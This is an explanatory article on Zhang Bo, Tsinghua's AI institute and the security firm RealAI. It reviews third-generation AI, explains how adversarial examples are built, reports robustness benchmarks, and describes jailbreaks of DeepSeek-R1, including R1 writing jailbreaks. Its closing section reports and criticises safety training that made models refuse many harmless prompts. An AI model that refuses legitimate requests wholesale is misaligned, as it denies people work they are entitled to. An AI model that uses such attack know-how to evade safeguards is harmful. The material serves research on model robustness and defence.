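# Zhang Bo and RealAI, the Tsinghua spin-off for secure and trustworthy AI

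## How RealAI came out of Zhang Bo's institute at Tsinghua

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that sells tools for protecting AI systems against attack and for detecting pictures, video and sound forged by AI. It dates its founding to July 2018 and traces its origin to Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute's first head was Zhang Bo (张钹), a computer scientist who by then had worked on AI for forty years. Zhang calls for a "third generation" of AI that people can understand and depend on, and RealAI has adopted the phrase for its own work. The documents indicate that RealAI grew up around the institute Zhang led, but that somebody else runs the company.

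### Zhang Bo and the two kinds of AI

Zhang, born in 1935 in Fujian province, graduated from Tsinghua's department of automatic control in 1958 and has taught at the university ever since, according to Tsinghua's undated biography of him, *张钹院士简介*. He turned to AI in 1978 and was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982. He helped build up the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems and directed it from 1990 to 1996, according to a later biography by the World Robot Conference. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1995, which is why Chinese sources call him "Academician Zhang". He became dean of Tsinghua's new AI institute in mid-2018 and later its honorary director, though neither biography gives a date for that change. In 2019 he became the second scientist to win the Wu Wenjun prize for highest achievement in AI, according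 to *张钹*, a topic page about him on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

His research covers the two approaches that have dominated the field, and the idea of a third generation is hard to understand without knowing how they differ.

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit statements and rules, and a program reasons from them. A symbolic program for approving loans might have a rule that an applicant with an unpaid debt and no regular income gets no loan. The program checks each condition in turn, so anyone who doubts the answer can follow the same steps and find the rule responsible. But somebody has to write the rules. People can do this adequately for loans, but it works badly for photographs because nobody can state in rules what makes a patch of pixels a cat.

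Deep learning replaces hand-written rules with a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training starts with more or less random weights. The network predicts the label of a photograph, then a procedure measures the error and works out which way to shift each weight to reduce it. This repeats over a great many photographs. The trained network can be very accurate, but what it has learned is spread over a huge number of weights that no one can read as reasons. Someone can also make the network misclassify a picture by deliberately altering it slightly. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and this weakness matters for RealAI's business.

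Tsinghua's account of Zhang's research begins with quotient space theory, which belongs mostly to the symbolic tradition and concerns solving a problem at several levels of detail. For example, a robot that has to cross a building can first treat each room as a single point and look for a chain of connected rooms. If there is no chain, there is no path, and the robot can skip the detailed search. If there is one, the robot only has to plan its movements inside those rooms. Mathematicians call lumping many points together into one "taking a quotient". Zhang also worked on neural networks, the family of models to which deep learning belongs. He analysed the performance of standard models and proposed a way of constructing a network from the top down, so he had experience with both approaches when he came to the third generation.

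### The founding in July 2018

Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, reported the creation of the institute on 13 July 2018. Zhang was to be dean, and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Google's Jeff Dean were to sit on committees. The institute would study the basic theory of AI and develop key technologies, working across education, business and industry, so links with companies were part of the plan from the start. By the summer of 2019, according to headlines that 雷峰网 collected, it had opened its eighth research centre.

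RealAI also dates its founding to July 2018, when the institute was only weeks old. Spin-offs usually follow years of work in a laboratory, but the institute cannot have produced a technology of its own in a few weeks. Whatever research RealAI began with must have come from earlier work by people who were joining the institute or were already at Tsinghua. The sources do not trace that work to particular people, and Zhang's association with the institute is not enough to attribute it to him.

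A Chinese university that incubates a company helps its staff or graduates turn research into a business. It may license patents to the company or contribute them in exchange for shares. It may also find the company offices in its science park, and investors tend to treat the university's name as a sort of guarantee. These arrangements don't put professors in charge, but they can make them shareholders. Under China's law on turning research results into products, revised in 2015, a public university that exchanges a technology for shares in a company must give at least half of those shares to the people who did most to develop and transfer it. No published account of RealAI's founding mentions such a transfer of shares to Zhang or anyone else.

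In a May 2025 recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) described its founding in a single phrase, 依托清华大学人工智能研究院发起设立, roughly "launched and set up on the strength of the Tsinghua AI institute". The phrase credits the institute with backing the company but does not say who founded it, an omission that Chinese grammar allows. 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a venture-capital site's report on the company's latest funding, contains the identical phrase. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) has what looks like an English version of it. All three accounts almost certainly come from the company's own publicity, so they should count as one source.

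Notrice also gets the English name of Zhang Bo's institute wrong, which could mislead anyone looking into his role. It gives "Institute for AI Industry Research", a different Tsinghua body founded by Zhang Yaqin. The Chinese name beside it is correct.

Other journalists use a birth metaphor for the connection. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, wrote of a team "born from" the institute. 温 (2026), in *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人*, a video report for the *Beijing Youth Daily*, used the similar phrase 脱胎于. Neither explains what the institute handed over to RealAI.

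The World Internet Conference (2021), an industry gathering that China hosts, credited Tsinghua University with "technical support" for RealAI's main platform. Craft's *RealAI*, an entry in a company database, puts the headquarters on the 19th floor of a building in Tsinghua Science Park. 投中网 (2026) listed a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni among the investors, although the fund is not part of the university. These limited details are consistent with an incubated company, but they don't include a list of patents, a sum of money or the number of staff who moved to the company.

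### Tian Tian and Zhu Jun

RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian (田天), speaks for the company. *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a short profile in the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报), credits Tian with positioning the business as an AI security company when most AI firms were pursuing accuracy and new applications. The profile calls RealAI Tian's "own enterprise" (自己的企业). The report by 温 appeared in a series on young people starting businesses. Neither wording formally states that Tian founded the company, but both present RealAI as Tian's venture, and neither source describes Zhang in a comparable way.

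Tian's public role also extends beyond occasional interviews. When RealAI launched a tool for detecting AI-made content in June 2024, Sun (2024), in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, quoted Tian as saying, "If we don't address AI safety now, we may not get another chance." In November 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a first-person article by Tian, 人民日报's *用“火眼金睛”识破换脸把戏* (2026), which describes detecting face-swapped video as one of the problems "my team and I" are working on. The evidence therefore suggests that Tian directs the company day to day.

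Zhu Jun (朱军), a Tsinghua professor and Zhang's colleague and co-author, seems the natural link between Zhang's ideas and a company selling AI security, but that is only a guess. RealAI's recruitment notice, 投中网 and Notrice do not mention him in their accounts of the founding. His academic partnership with Zhang is well established, but it is unclear whether he contributed research, money or only advice in July 2018.

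### Zhang's formal position

Some accounts call Zhang and Zhu joint chief scientists of RealAI. The title is plausible for Zhang, since Chinese technology companies often give it to a senior academic who keeps his university job, and it need not involve management. But it is missing from several documents where one might expect it.

Tsinghua's biography dates from Zhang's time as dean, so from mid-2018 or later. It goes through his other appointments in some detail, down to a past deputy editorship of a computing journal, and has no post at RealAI. I would not lean on that very hard if I were

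 writing the company's history, because biographies of this kind list academic and state appointments and often leave business out. RealAI's recruitment notice is better evidence. A company trying to attract young engineers has every reason to mention that a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is its chief scientist, and RealAI's description of itself names the institute and third-generation AI but not Zhang. Even so, a notice from 2025 cannot rule out a title that he held in 2018 and later gave up. Without a company, university or established news source behind it, the title is unconfirmed.

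The sources also don't show whether Zhang owns shares in RealAI. Craft records a valuation of 2 billion yuan for the company in July 2021, so even a one per cent stake would have been worth 20 million yuan, a substantial tie. Zhang is not among the investors that 投中网 and Notrice name, but their lists are incomplete, cover only new investors and leave out any shares the founders hold. China's public company register would be the place to check. The sources don't mention a board seat for Zhang or an appearance by him at a company event.

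The closest documented tie is the World Internet Conference's description of RealAI's platform, a set of tools for attacking and defending AI models, computing on private data and detecting deepfakes. It says the platform is based on the theory of third-generation AI "proposed by Academician Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University". It lists RealAI as the main developer and Tsinghua as the technical supporter, and gives Zhang no company affiliation. The description praises the platform's "world-leading technologies", which suggests that RealAI supplied much of the wording. If so, it is good evidence that the company wanted to present itself as carrying out Zhang's programme, but much weaker evidence that he took part in the work.

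Beyond this, the link between Zhang and RealAI rests on the institute they share. 雷峰网 features an article about RealAI's departure from Tsinghua on its topic page for Zhang, so its editors evidently see the two as connected. But Zhang is also associated with other Tsinghua bodies. *Academic Members*, a staff page of the university's separate institute for the international governance of AI, lists him alongside Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A scientist as senior as Zhang Bo lends his name to many bodies without directing their daily work, and the shared institute alone does not show that he directed RealAI's.

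## What Zhang Bo has written and said about safe AI and about companies

Zhang's fullest account of third-generation AI is a 22-page review article, *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), which Zhang, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020) wrote for an anniversary issue of a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal. All three list the Tsinghua AI institute as their affiliation, and their biographical notes mention no company, although RealAI was two years old by then. Much of the research they describe comes from their own team, and the article does not distinguish Zhang's ideas from Zhu's or Su's.

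### The case against symbolic AI and deep learning

Zhang and his co-authors credit symbolic AI with one great strength, its ability to combine simple statements into complicated ones, which makes step-by-step reasoning possible. Early researchers hoped to find general methods of reasoning, but these only worked on toy problems such as stacking blocks. Programs became useful once people gave them specialised knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, drew on 700,000 games by masters, and its builders tuned about 6,000 parameters in the formula it used to judge a position.

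Chess is an easy case, though, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. Most human decisions involve missing information. People also have to supply the program's knowledge, and the three liken building a usable database of common sense to a Manhattan Project. Another of their objections is what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. A programmer decides that the symbol DOG stands for dogs, and the program only manipulates it by rules, whereas a child connects the word to things seen and heard.

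Their case against deep learning starts from its mathematics. Training looks for the function *f* that makes the average error as small as possible:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is. As the number of examples grows, f* should approach the true relation between photographs and labels, but only if the choice of network and error measure does not depend on the data, the number of examples is huge, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data are never both complete and free of noise, but the results can still be excellent. By 2015 a Microsoft network misclassified 3.57% of images on a standard test, compared with 5.1% for people.

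In one experiment by Zhang's team, a network recognised a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture "dog" with 99.99% confidence. In another experiment, they found a unit inside a network that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The unit also responded to altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch, and the network classified them as birds. Zhang and his colleagues conclude that deep learning detects recurring fragments where a person would see a head, a wing and a tail.

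Incomplete data explain why a network fails on things unlike its training examples, but they don't explain nearly as well why invisible noise makes it misidentify a familiar mountain. The observation about fragments comes closer to explaining the second failure, and the proposed remedy depends on that observation.

### Dual-space, single-space and triple-space models

Symbolic AI used knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and deep learning replaced the knowledge with data. The three define third-generation AI as AI that would use all four.

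In their dual-space model, one part of the system handles perception with vectors (the lists of numbers that neural networks process), and another reasons with symbols. The hard step, which they call "raising", is turning the numbers from a picture into symbols that stand for real parts of objects. A picture of a dog would become symbols for legs, a head and a tail in a certain arrangement, and knowledge about dogs would guide the search for those parts. The system would also have to learn by acting, since the meaning of "eating" or "sleeping" is hard to learn from pictures alone.

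They cite Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example for the reasoning side. Watson drew on the equivalent of 200 million pages of text, generated about 100 candidate answers to a question and scored each one against the evidence. Work on perception had made less progress. The team trained a six-layer network on simple pictures until some of its output units responded to the outlines of faces, cars, elephants and birds. Raising also requires learning the parts and sub-parts of those objects, which the network did not do.

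The single-space model keeps everything in vectors, mainly because computers process them quickly. Words therefore have to become vectors too. One method the article describes, Skip-gram, estimates how likely a word c is to appear near a word w:

p(c | w) = exp(v(c)·v(w)) / Σ exp(v(c′)·v(w))

Each v is a word's vector, and the product v(c)·v(w) is large when the two vectors point the same way. The sum covers all the candidate words c′, so the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the vectors until words that occur together get high probabilities. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, although much of their meaning is lost. The team tried combining such vectors with features from pictures to answer multiple-choice questions about a diagram and a passage of text, such as how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust. The system did only slightly better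 than random guessing.

The triple-space model joins these two designs. It puts a layer of vectors that carry some meaning between the raw features and the symbols, and information passes up and down. Zhang and his co-authors recommend it because they don't know which route will work. Too little is known about the brain for them to be confident of copying it, and they can't say how far better algorithms will fix deep learning's faults. Combining the two routes is a sensible way to spread research effort, but they describe no working system built on the model.

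### Does knowledge make a model harder to fool?

Zhang and his colleagues expect AI systems to become robust and explainable at the same time. A network that identifies dogs by patches of fur will accept any image with the right patches, but a system that has to find legs, a head and a tail should reject a picture of a mountain. It can also show which parts it found.

The claim about explainability is plausible. If the system wrongly detects a dog, an engineer can look at the list of parts and see that it detected four legs on a rock face. But the dual-space model still relies on a neural network to detect the legs from pixels, and an attacker can search for noise that makes the network detect legs, a head and a tail all at once. The symbolic part will then reason correctly from false inputs and reach the wrong answer.

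Knowledge could still make the attack harder. Fooling several part detectors consistently may take more noise than fooling one classifier, and a rule can flag parts that don't fit together. How much this helps depends on whether the detectors have different weaknesses. They may well share the same ones, since, according to the article, attacks carry over easily from one deep-learning model to another.

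The team's own experiments leave the question open. In one project they used topics extracted from text to guide the training of an image network. In simplified notation, the network minimised

−log p(y | x) + λ·I(φ(x), s)

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second is a penalty that ties the network's internal features φ(x) to the human-readable topics s, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The article presents this as an improvement in explainability. It also offers two defences against adversarial examples, a filter that removes the noise and a group of networks trained to differ in their predictions about the wrong answers, but neither adds symbolic knowledge.

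Zhang and his co-authors admit that new attacks have quickly broken many defences. They blame this partly on deep learning's lack of understanding and conclude that combining knowledge with data will be an important way to make AI robust. They may be right, but the failure of other defences isn't evidence that this one will work. A fair test would train two systems on the same data, give only one of them the extra knowledge, and let an attacker who knows the rules try to fool both. They report no such test, so their claim that knowledge makes a model harder to fool is only plausible, though they give good reasons to think it makes a model easier to inspect.

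### The two paradigms and the Unique Games proof

The article's boldest claim is that neither paradigm can reach true human intelligence alone. That was easier to maintain in 2020, before OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method for doing so exists. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

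This is strong evidence against the article's picture of deep learning. A learned model had to produce a long chain of abstract reasoning that specialists had failed to find, which is hard to describe as matching local fragments. Anyone who took the 2020 article to mean that neural networks could not do original reasoning without a built-in symbolic reasoner would have been wrong.

Lean, by contrast, is the kind of program that symbolic AI's founders had in mind. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the network that found the proof. They only have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement really is the Unique Games Conjecture. In this setting, symbols do provide the reliability that Zhang wants from them.

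They can do so because mathematics is already written in symbols. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't involve deciding whether a patch of pixels is a leg, so the proof doesn't show that symbolic knowledge would protect a face-recognition system. A model's skill at mathematics also doesn't show that its vision is hard to fool.

It is also unclear what would count as a single paradigm. Zhang and his co-authors call AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the peak of second-generation AI. Yet they list among its algorithms tree search, a classic symbolic technique for searching through possible moves. If AlphaGo counts as deep learning, a network that works with the proof assistant Lean might too. The claim has held up better as advice about making AI reliable than as a limit on what learned models can discover.

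### "Very fragile" algorithms

Zhang put the argument to a wider audience in June 2021. In *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*, published in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, Cheng (2021) quoted Zhang as saying that "existing AI algorithms are very fragile" and that innovation and safety governance are "equally important". Zhang said this was because real conditions can differ greatly from those in training. Developers of a self-driving car, for instance, can't simulate every emergency. Zhang added that the same weakness leaves AI open to attack, and called for a new generation of AI built on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, the four ingredients in the 2020 article.

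In his remarks to *China Daily*, Zhang did not distinguish between unfamiliar roads and deliberate attacks, which are different problems. More varied training data may prepare a car for snow, but an attacker will look for whatever the training missed.

His tone had become more urgent by the following year. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became nearly as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes the speech in translation. Zhang dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons, but treated fraud with deepfakes (convincing AI forgeries of a person's face or voice) as a present danger. He wanted laws and public pressure to address deliberate misuse, and recommended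 rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout research, development and use to address accidents.

### Zhang's words and RealAI's slogans

Cheng's *China Daily* article mentions RealAI only in connection with Tian Tian, whom Cheng quotes on data leaks and on keeping applications controllable. Cheng identifies Zhang by his university and academy posts, and Zhang does not mention the company.

About two weeks later, 马 (2021), in *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*, reported on RealAI's launch of a deepfake detector at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The report appeared in a different newspaper, the science ministry's *Science and Technology Daily*. 马 calls Zhang the company's chief scientist, a title that otherwise lacked an established news source. The report supports it at least for July 2021. Logogram also uses the title and notes that the post gives Zhang some incentive to stress safety.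 Reports of product launches often follow the company's press material, so the description may well be RealAI's own. 马 does not say when Zhang took the post or what it involved.

The launch report also doesn't quote Zhang; only Tian and a vice-president speak for RealAI. Ma (马) explains third-generation AI as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" AI and describes the detector as based on it. This explanation keeps the aims of the 2020 article but omits the method, so a detector made entirely by deep learning could fit it. In its 2025 recruitment notice, RealAI similarly claims to work on "safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible" third-generation AI (安全、可信、可靠和可拓展). This repeats the list of aims in the article's abstract almost word for word, but the notice doesn't mention symbols or knowledge. These descriptions don't establish whether the products carry out the programme.

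"Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is a stock phrase in Chinese policy and industry for technology that works reliably and stays under its operators' control. RealAI's main platform has "controllable" in its name, and the World Internet Conference traced that platform to Zhang's theory. According to Logogram, Zhang regards poor controllability as a fault of deep learning. But his view of control is more qualified than the slogan. He has also said that machines cannot become intelligent while completely obeying human control, and that people will have to give them some freedom and initiative.

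None of these accounts quotes Zhang on RealAI's mission, its products or his reasons for joining it. He may have discussed these at a launch or forum that the accounts don't cover. Until such a statement turns up, the phrases linking his theory to the company should be attributed to RealAI and those who reported on it.

### The AGI-Next speech

Zhang spoke about companies in general in his closing remarks at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Tsinghua hosted with the AI company Zhipu on January 10, 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes an abridged English translation of the remarks.

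Zhang said AI may stop being a mere tool and become a "subject", something that acts in its own right. He described three levels. A functional subject carries out tasks, and Zhang thought AI had already reached this level and welcomed it. A responsibility subject could answer for its actions, which he considered desirable but technically very difficult. A conscious subject, the kind people fear most, would have experiences of its own. Zhang told company leaders that they could concentrate on the first two levels and needn't think as far ahead as consciousness.

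Even so, he wanted them to consider alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values or intentions. Zhang doubted that humans set the right standard, saying they are "also greedy and deceptive" while machines originally had no such traits. This is a reasonable objection to making machines copy human behaviour. It is weaker if alignment means following values that people endorse on reflection, because most people who deceive others don't think deception is a good rule for machines. Zhang's claim about machines' original traits also doesn't fit language models well, since they learn from human writing, some of which is deceitful.

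Zhang went on to say that governance should above all be "the governance of humans", meaning researchers and users. This fits his three levels, because if no machine can yet answer for its actions, the people who build and use it must be responsible. His emphasis had changed since 2020, when he and his co-authors looked for safety in the design of the model, but the two approaches are compatible. His Wuzhen speech had already combined legal limits on misuse with technical evaluation.

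Zhang then said that before large language models appeared, he had "strongly opposed" his students starting businesses, and that some of their parents had agreed with him. He now thinks the most outstanding students should start businesses. He wants entrepreneurs to turn knowledge and ethics into tools that everyone can use, like water or electricity, and to take responsibility for governance as well as for their companies.

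RealAI was set up in July 2018, well before the large language models Zhang seems to have had in mind, so the remark is slight evidence against his having urged its founders to start the company. It doesn't rule out a role for him. Zhang was speaking of his own students, and neither ChinaTalk nor the reports on RealAI identify Tian as one of them. He could have made an exception for RealAI, or the institute could have backed it without its dean having proposed the idea. Other companies were also leaving Tsinghua around then. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, told the same conference that Zhipu had been spun off from the university's research in 2019. The remark isn't evidence about whether Zhang advised RealAI later, since he could have opposed student businesses in principle and still served as its chief scientist by 2021. He did not mention RealAI in the translated speech.

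### Tian Tian's deadline

Sun reported that Tian made two arguments when warning in June 2024 that there may be no second chance to address AI safety. The first was that developers needed a comprehensive safety system before they reached superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Tian cited the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton for the view that the matter was extremely urgent and that a missed opportunity might be impossible to recover. The second, commercial argument was that large models had few uses in serious settings because of safety concerns, and that without a solution "no one will trust or use AI" there. Tian was still making the commercial case in July 2026, telling 北京青年报 that safer and more controllable AI could help people with more complex decisions.

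These arguments need different evidence. Slow adoption by banks or government offices would support the commercial argument, but those customers can buy later. Only the argument about superintelligence gives a reason to think the chance will disappear. Tian made both arguments while launching a tool for detecting AI-made content, which addresses present-day fraud but does little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

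Zhang shares the worry about superintelligence. According to Logogram, he has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own, and has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. But he has mostly seen the urgent problem in the systems people already use, and his main remedy is a long programme of basic research, which might easily miss the deadline set by Tian's warning. By October 2024 he was stressing embodied AI, which acts in the physical world, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024). This continues the 2020 article's idea that machines must learn some concepts by acting. At AGI-Next, Zhang, an academic, told company leaders that they could leave the most distant danger aside, although Tian, who runs a company, had used the prospect of superintelligence to argue for acting at once.

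## Experiments on fooling and hardening AI models

Zhu Jun's research group at Tsinghua has spent years measuring how easily people can fool AI models and the extent to which better training can prevent it. Several of the group's papers list RealAI as an affiliation alongside the university. Zhang Bo is not an author of any of the papers below, but he sat on the committee for a thesis from the same work. RealAI applied the idea of fooling AI models to real products in its best-known experiment, which used printed glasses to unlock 19 phones.

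### How a tiny change flips an answer

A picture reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers x, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If y is the correct label and ℓ measures how wrong the model f is, an attacker looks for the change d that does the most damage:

d* = arg max ℓ(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε keeps every number close to its original value, so a person still sees the same picture. If the model now gets the label wrong, x + d* is an adversarial example. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) use this definition in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and point out that the problem usually can't be solved exactly. Attackers therefore approximate a solution. They work out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the error, move each number a small step in that direction, and repeat.

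A simple linear model shows why such small steps are enough. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", and one picture scores +0.5. An attacker subtracts 0.01 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.5. The model's answer is no longer "cat", although each input has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

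The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If the attacker moved each input up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundred times less than in the deliberate attack. This is why a model can cope with noise from a grainy camera but fail against deliberate noise that is no stronger. Deep networks are not linear, but the quickest attacks work well by treating them as linear over short distances.

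The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

min over w of E[ max over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f_w(x + d), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training pictures. At each step the computer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly. In the linear case the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training favours a smaller sum. If a model reached +0.5 using only 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, the same attack would lower its score by just 0.05. But the model would ignore the other 9,900 inputs and any useful information they held, so making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

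### What the benchmarks found

Researchers had often tested their own defences against only a few attacks, so Dong and Zhu's team tested 15 attack methods on 16 models, most of which had some defence, under the same conditions. One set of tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with ε set at 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

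The undefended model classified 92.6% of normal pictures correctly, but 0.0% under a repeated-step attack by someone who knew its weights. For half the pictures, a change of about 0.002, roughly half of one brightness step, was enough to fool it. Two adversarially trained models scored 48.3% and 56.8% under the same attack, but only 87.3% and 84.9% on normal pictures.

Most of the other defences did badly. Compressing the picture first left accuracy at 3.2%. Training a group of networks to disagree about the wrong answers, one of the two defences in the 2020 article by Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su Hang, left it at 12.2%. Tianyu Pang helped devise that method and also co-wrote the benchmark, so the team was willing to publish poor results for its own ideas.

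Dong and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the size of ε. Of the two adversarially trained models, the one that did better against changes of 0.05 did worse against changes of 0.15, so a company that quotes a defence's accuracy at a single ε may have picked a flattering one. The attacker's knowledge mattered even more. The undefended model still got 70.3% right when the team prepared the altered pictures on a different model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a rival benchmark from other universities, warns that mistakes in testing tend to make models look more robust than they are.

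By 2023 the field had moved to larger pictures and better networks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best adversarially trained model scored 79.7% on normal photographs and 62.3% under a strong attack with ε at 4/255, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier model in the study. This is progress, but the attack still caused the model to misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it had got right, and the limit on the changes was half that in the CIFAR-10 test.

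In the same study, adversarial training sometimes made models worse at handling unfamiliar conditions, which complicates Zhang's remarks to *China Daily* treating such conditions and deliberate attacks as one weakness. For a large network called ConvNeXt-L, the training cut accuracy from 41.3% to 14.1% on a set of difficult but unaltered photographs and from 22.0% to 12.8% on objects seen from odd angles, though it raised accuracy on sketches from 40.1% to 45.1%. Hardening a car's vision system against attackers may therefore make it worse at handling an unusual view of the road.

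Liu and colleagues found that hardened models rely more on overall shape and less on fine detail. This supports the 2020 article's diagnosis about local fragments but gives little support to its proposed remedy of adding knowledge, because the improvement came from more deep learning with harder examples.

The author lists also help clarify Zhu's formal tie to RealAI, which the accounts of its founding left open. In 2019 only one author, Zihao Xiao, gave RealAI as an affiliation, and Zhu gave only Tsinghua. In 2023 both Zhu and Dong Yinpeng, his former doctoral student, listed RealAI as well. Zhu therefore had a formal tie to the company by then, but this doesn't establish whether he had one in 2018. Zhang Bo's documented link to the research is more modest, as an examiner of Dong's doctoral thesis. The front pages of Dong (2021), *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*,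 name Zhu as supervisor and Zhang as a member of the defence committee.

### Training language models to refuse

Language models have a related problem. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in January 2025, was an obvious candidate for safety improvements. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and says a separate risk-control system improves it, but people who download the model can run it without that system. Another study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on models from other companies.

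*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to make R1 models refuse harmful requests. The lead author is Yichi Zhang, and three of the six authors list RealAI as an affiliation, but neither Zhang Bo nor Zhu Jun is an author. The team noticed that R1 often mentioned a risk in its written reasoning but complied anyway. They gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, then discarded outputs that contained no plain refusal. They used the remaining 15,000 examples, a third of them responses to jailbreaks, to train five smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. The team blamed the damage done by earlier safety training on its unfamiliar style of reasoning, which they avoided by using examples from R1 itself.

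On a scale where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means full help, the largest model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 for plain harmful requests. Under two kinds of jailbreak, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27 and from 0.61 to 0.10. The model kept most of its reasoning ability. Its accuracy went from 95.9% to 95.7% on one set of mathematics problems and from 73.6% to 70.1% on harder competition problems. The paper reports a slightly higher average across five general tests, but this is due to a gain of more than seven points on a test of truthfulness. The average of the other four fell by about a point.

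A model that refused everything would get a perfect 0.00 for safety, however, so the refusals of harmless requests matter just as much. These are the percentages of prompts that each model refused outright, before and after training, in a test that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that merely sound dangerous:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
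|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| 8 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a "slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which is hard to accept for any of these models and plainly wrong for the 7-billion-parameter model. After training, that model barely distinguished between safe and harmful prompts. One trained model refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" The team suspects that the training data lacked harmless requests, which seems right because every example ended in a refusal. Even after training, the largest model complied fully with 31.8% of harmful prompts taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, down from 49.8%.

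An earlier and more elaborate method avoids some of this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, argue that jailbreaks succeed because models learn to refuse by reflex, in their first few words. Zhu and Dong are both authors and both list RealAI. Their method trains a model to analyse a request step by step before answering. From each step, a search program tries several continuations, follows them to a final answer and gives that answer a reward:

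R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

S is the answer's safety and H its helpfulness, each between −1 and 1. Since H + 2 is always at least 1, the reward R has the same sign as S, so any safe answer gets a higher reward than any unsafe one. Detailed instructions for a crime might get S = −1 and H = 1, for a reward of −3. A blunt refusal with S = 1 and H = −1 would get +1, and a refusal that also offered useful, harmless advice could get more. The program passes the rewards back to the earlier steps, and training then favours the better steps.

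With this method, a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.88 out of 1 for resisting harmful requests, 0.15 above the best alternative the team tried. Extra searching while answering raised the score to 0.94, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The model also became more helpful on a general test, probably in part because half of the 50,000 starting examples had nothing to do with refusing. One weakness is that the model itself supplies the ratings for S and H, so if it wrongly rates some kind of harmful answer as safe, the search will reward such answers.

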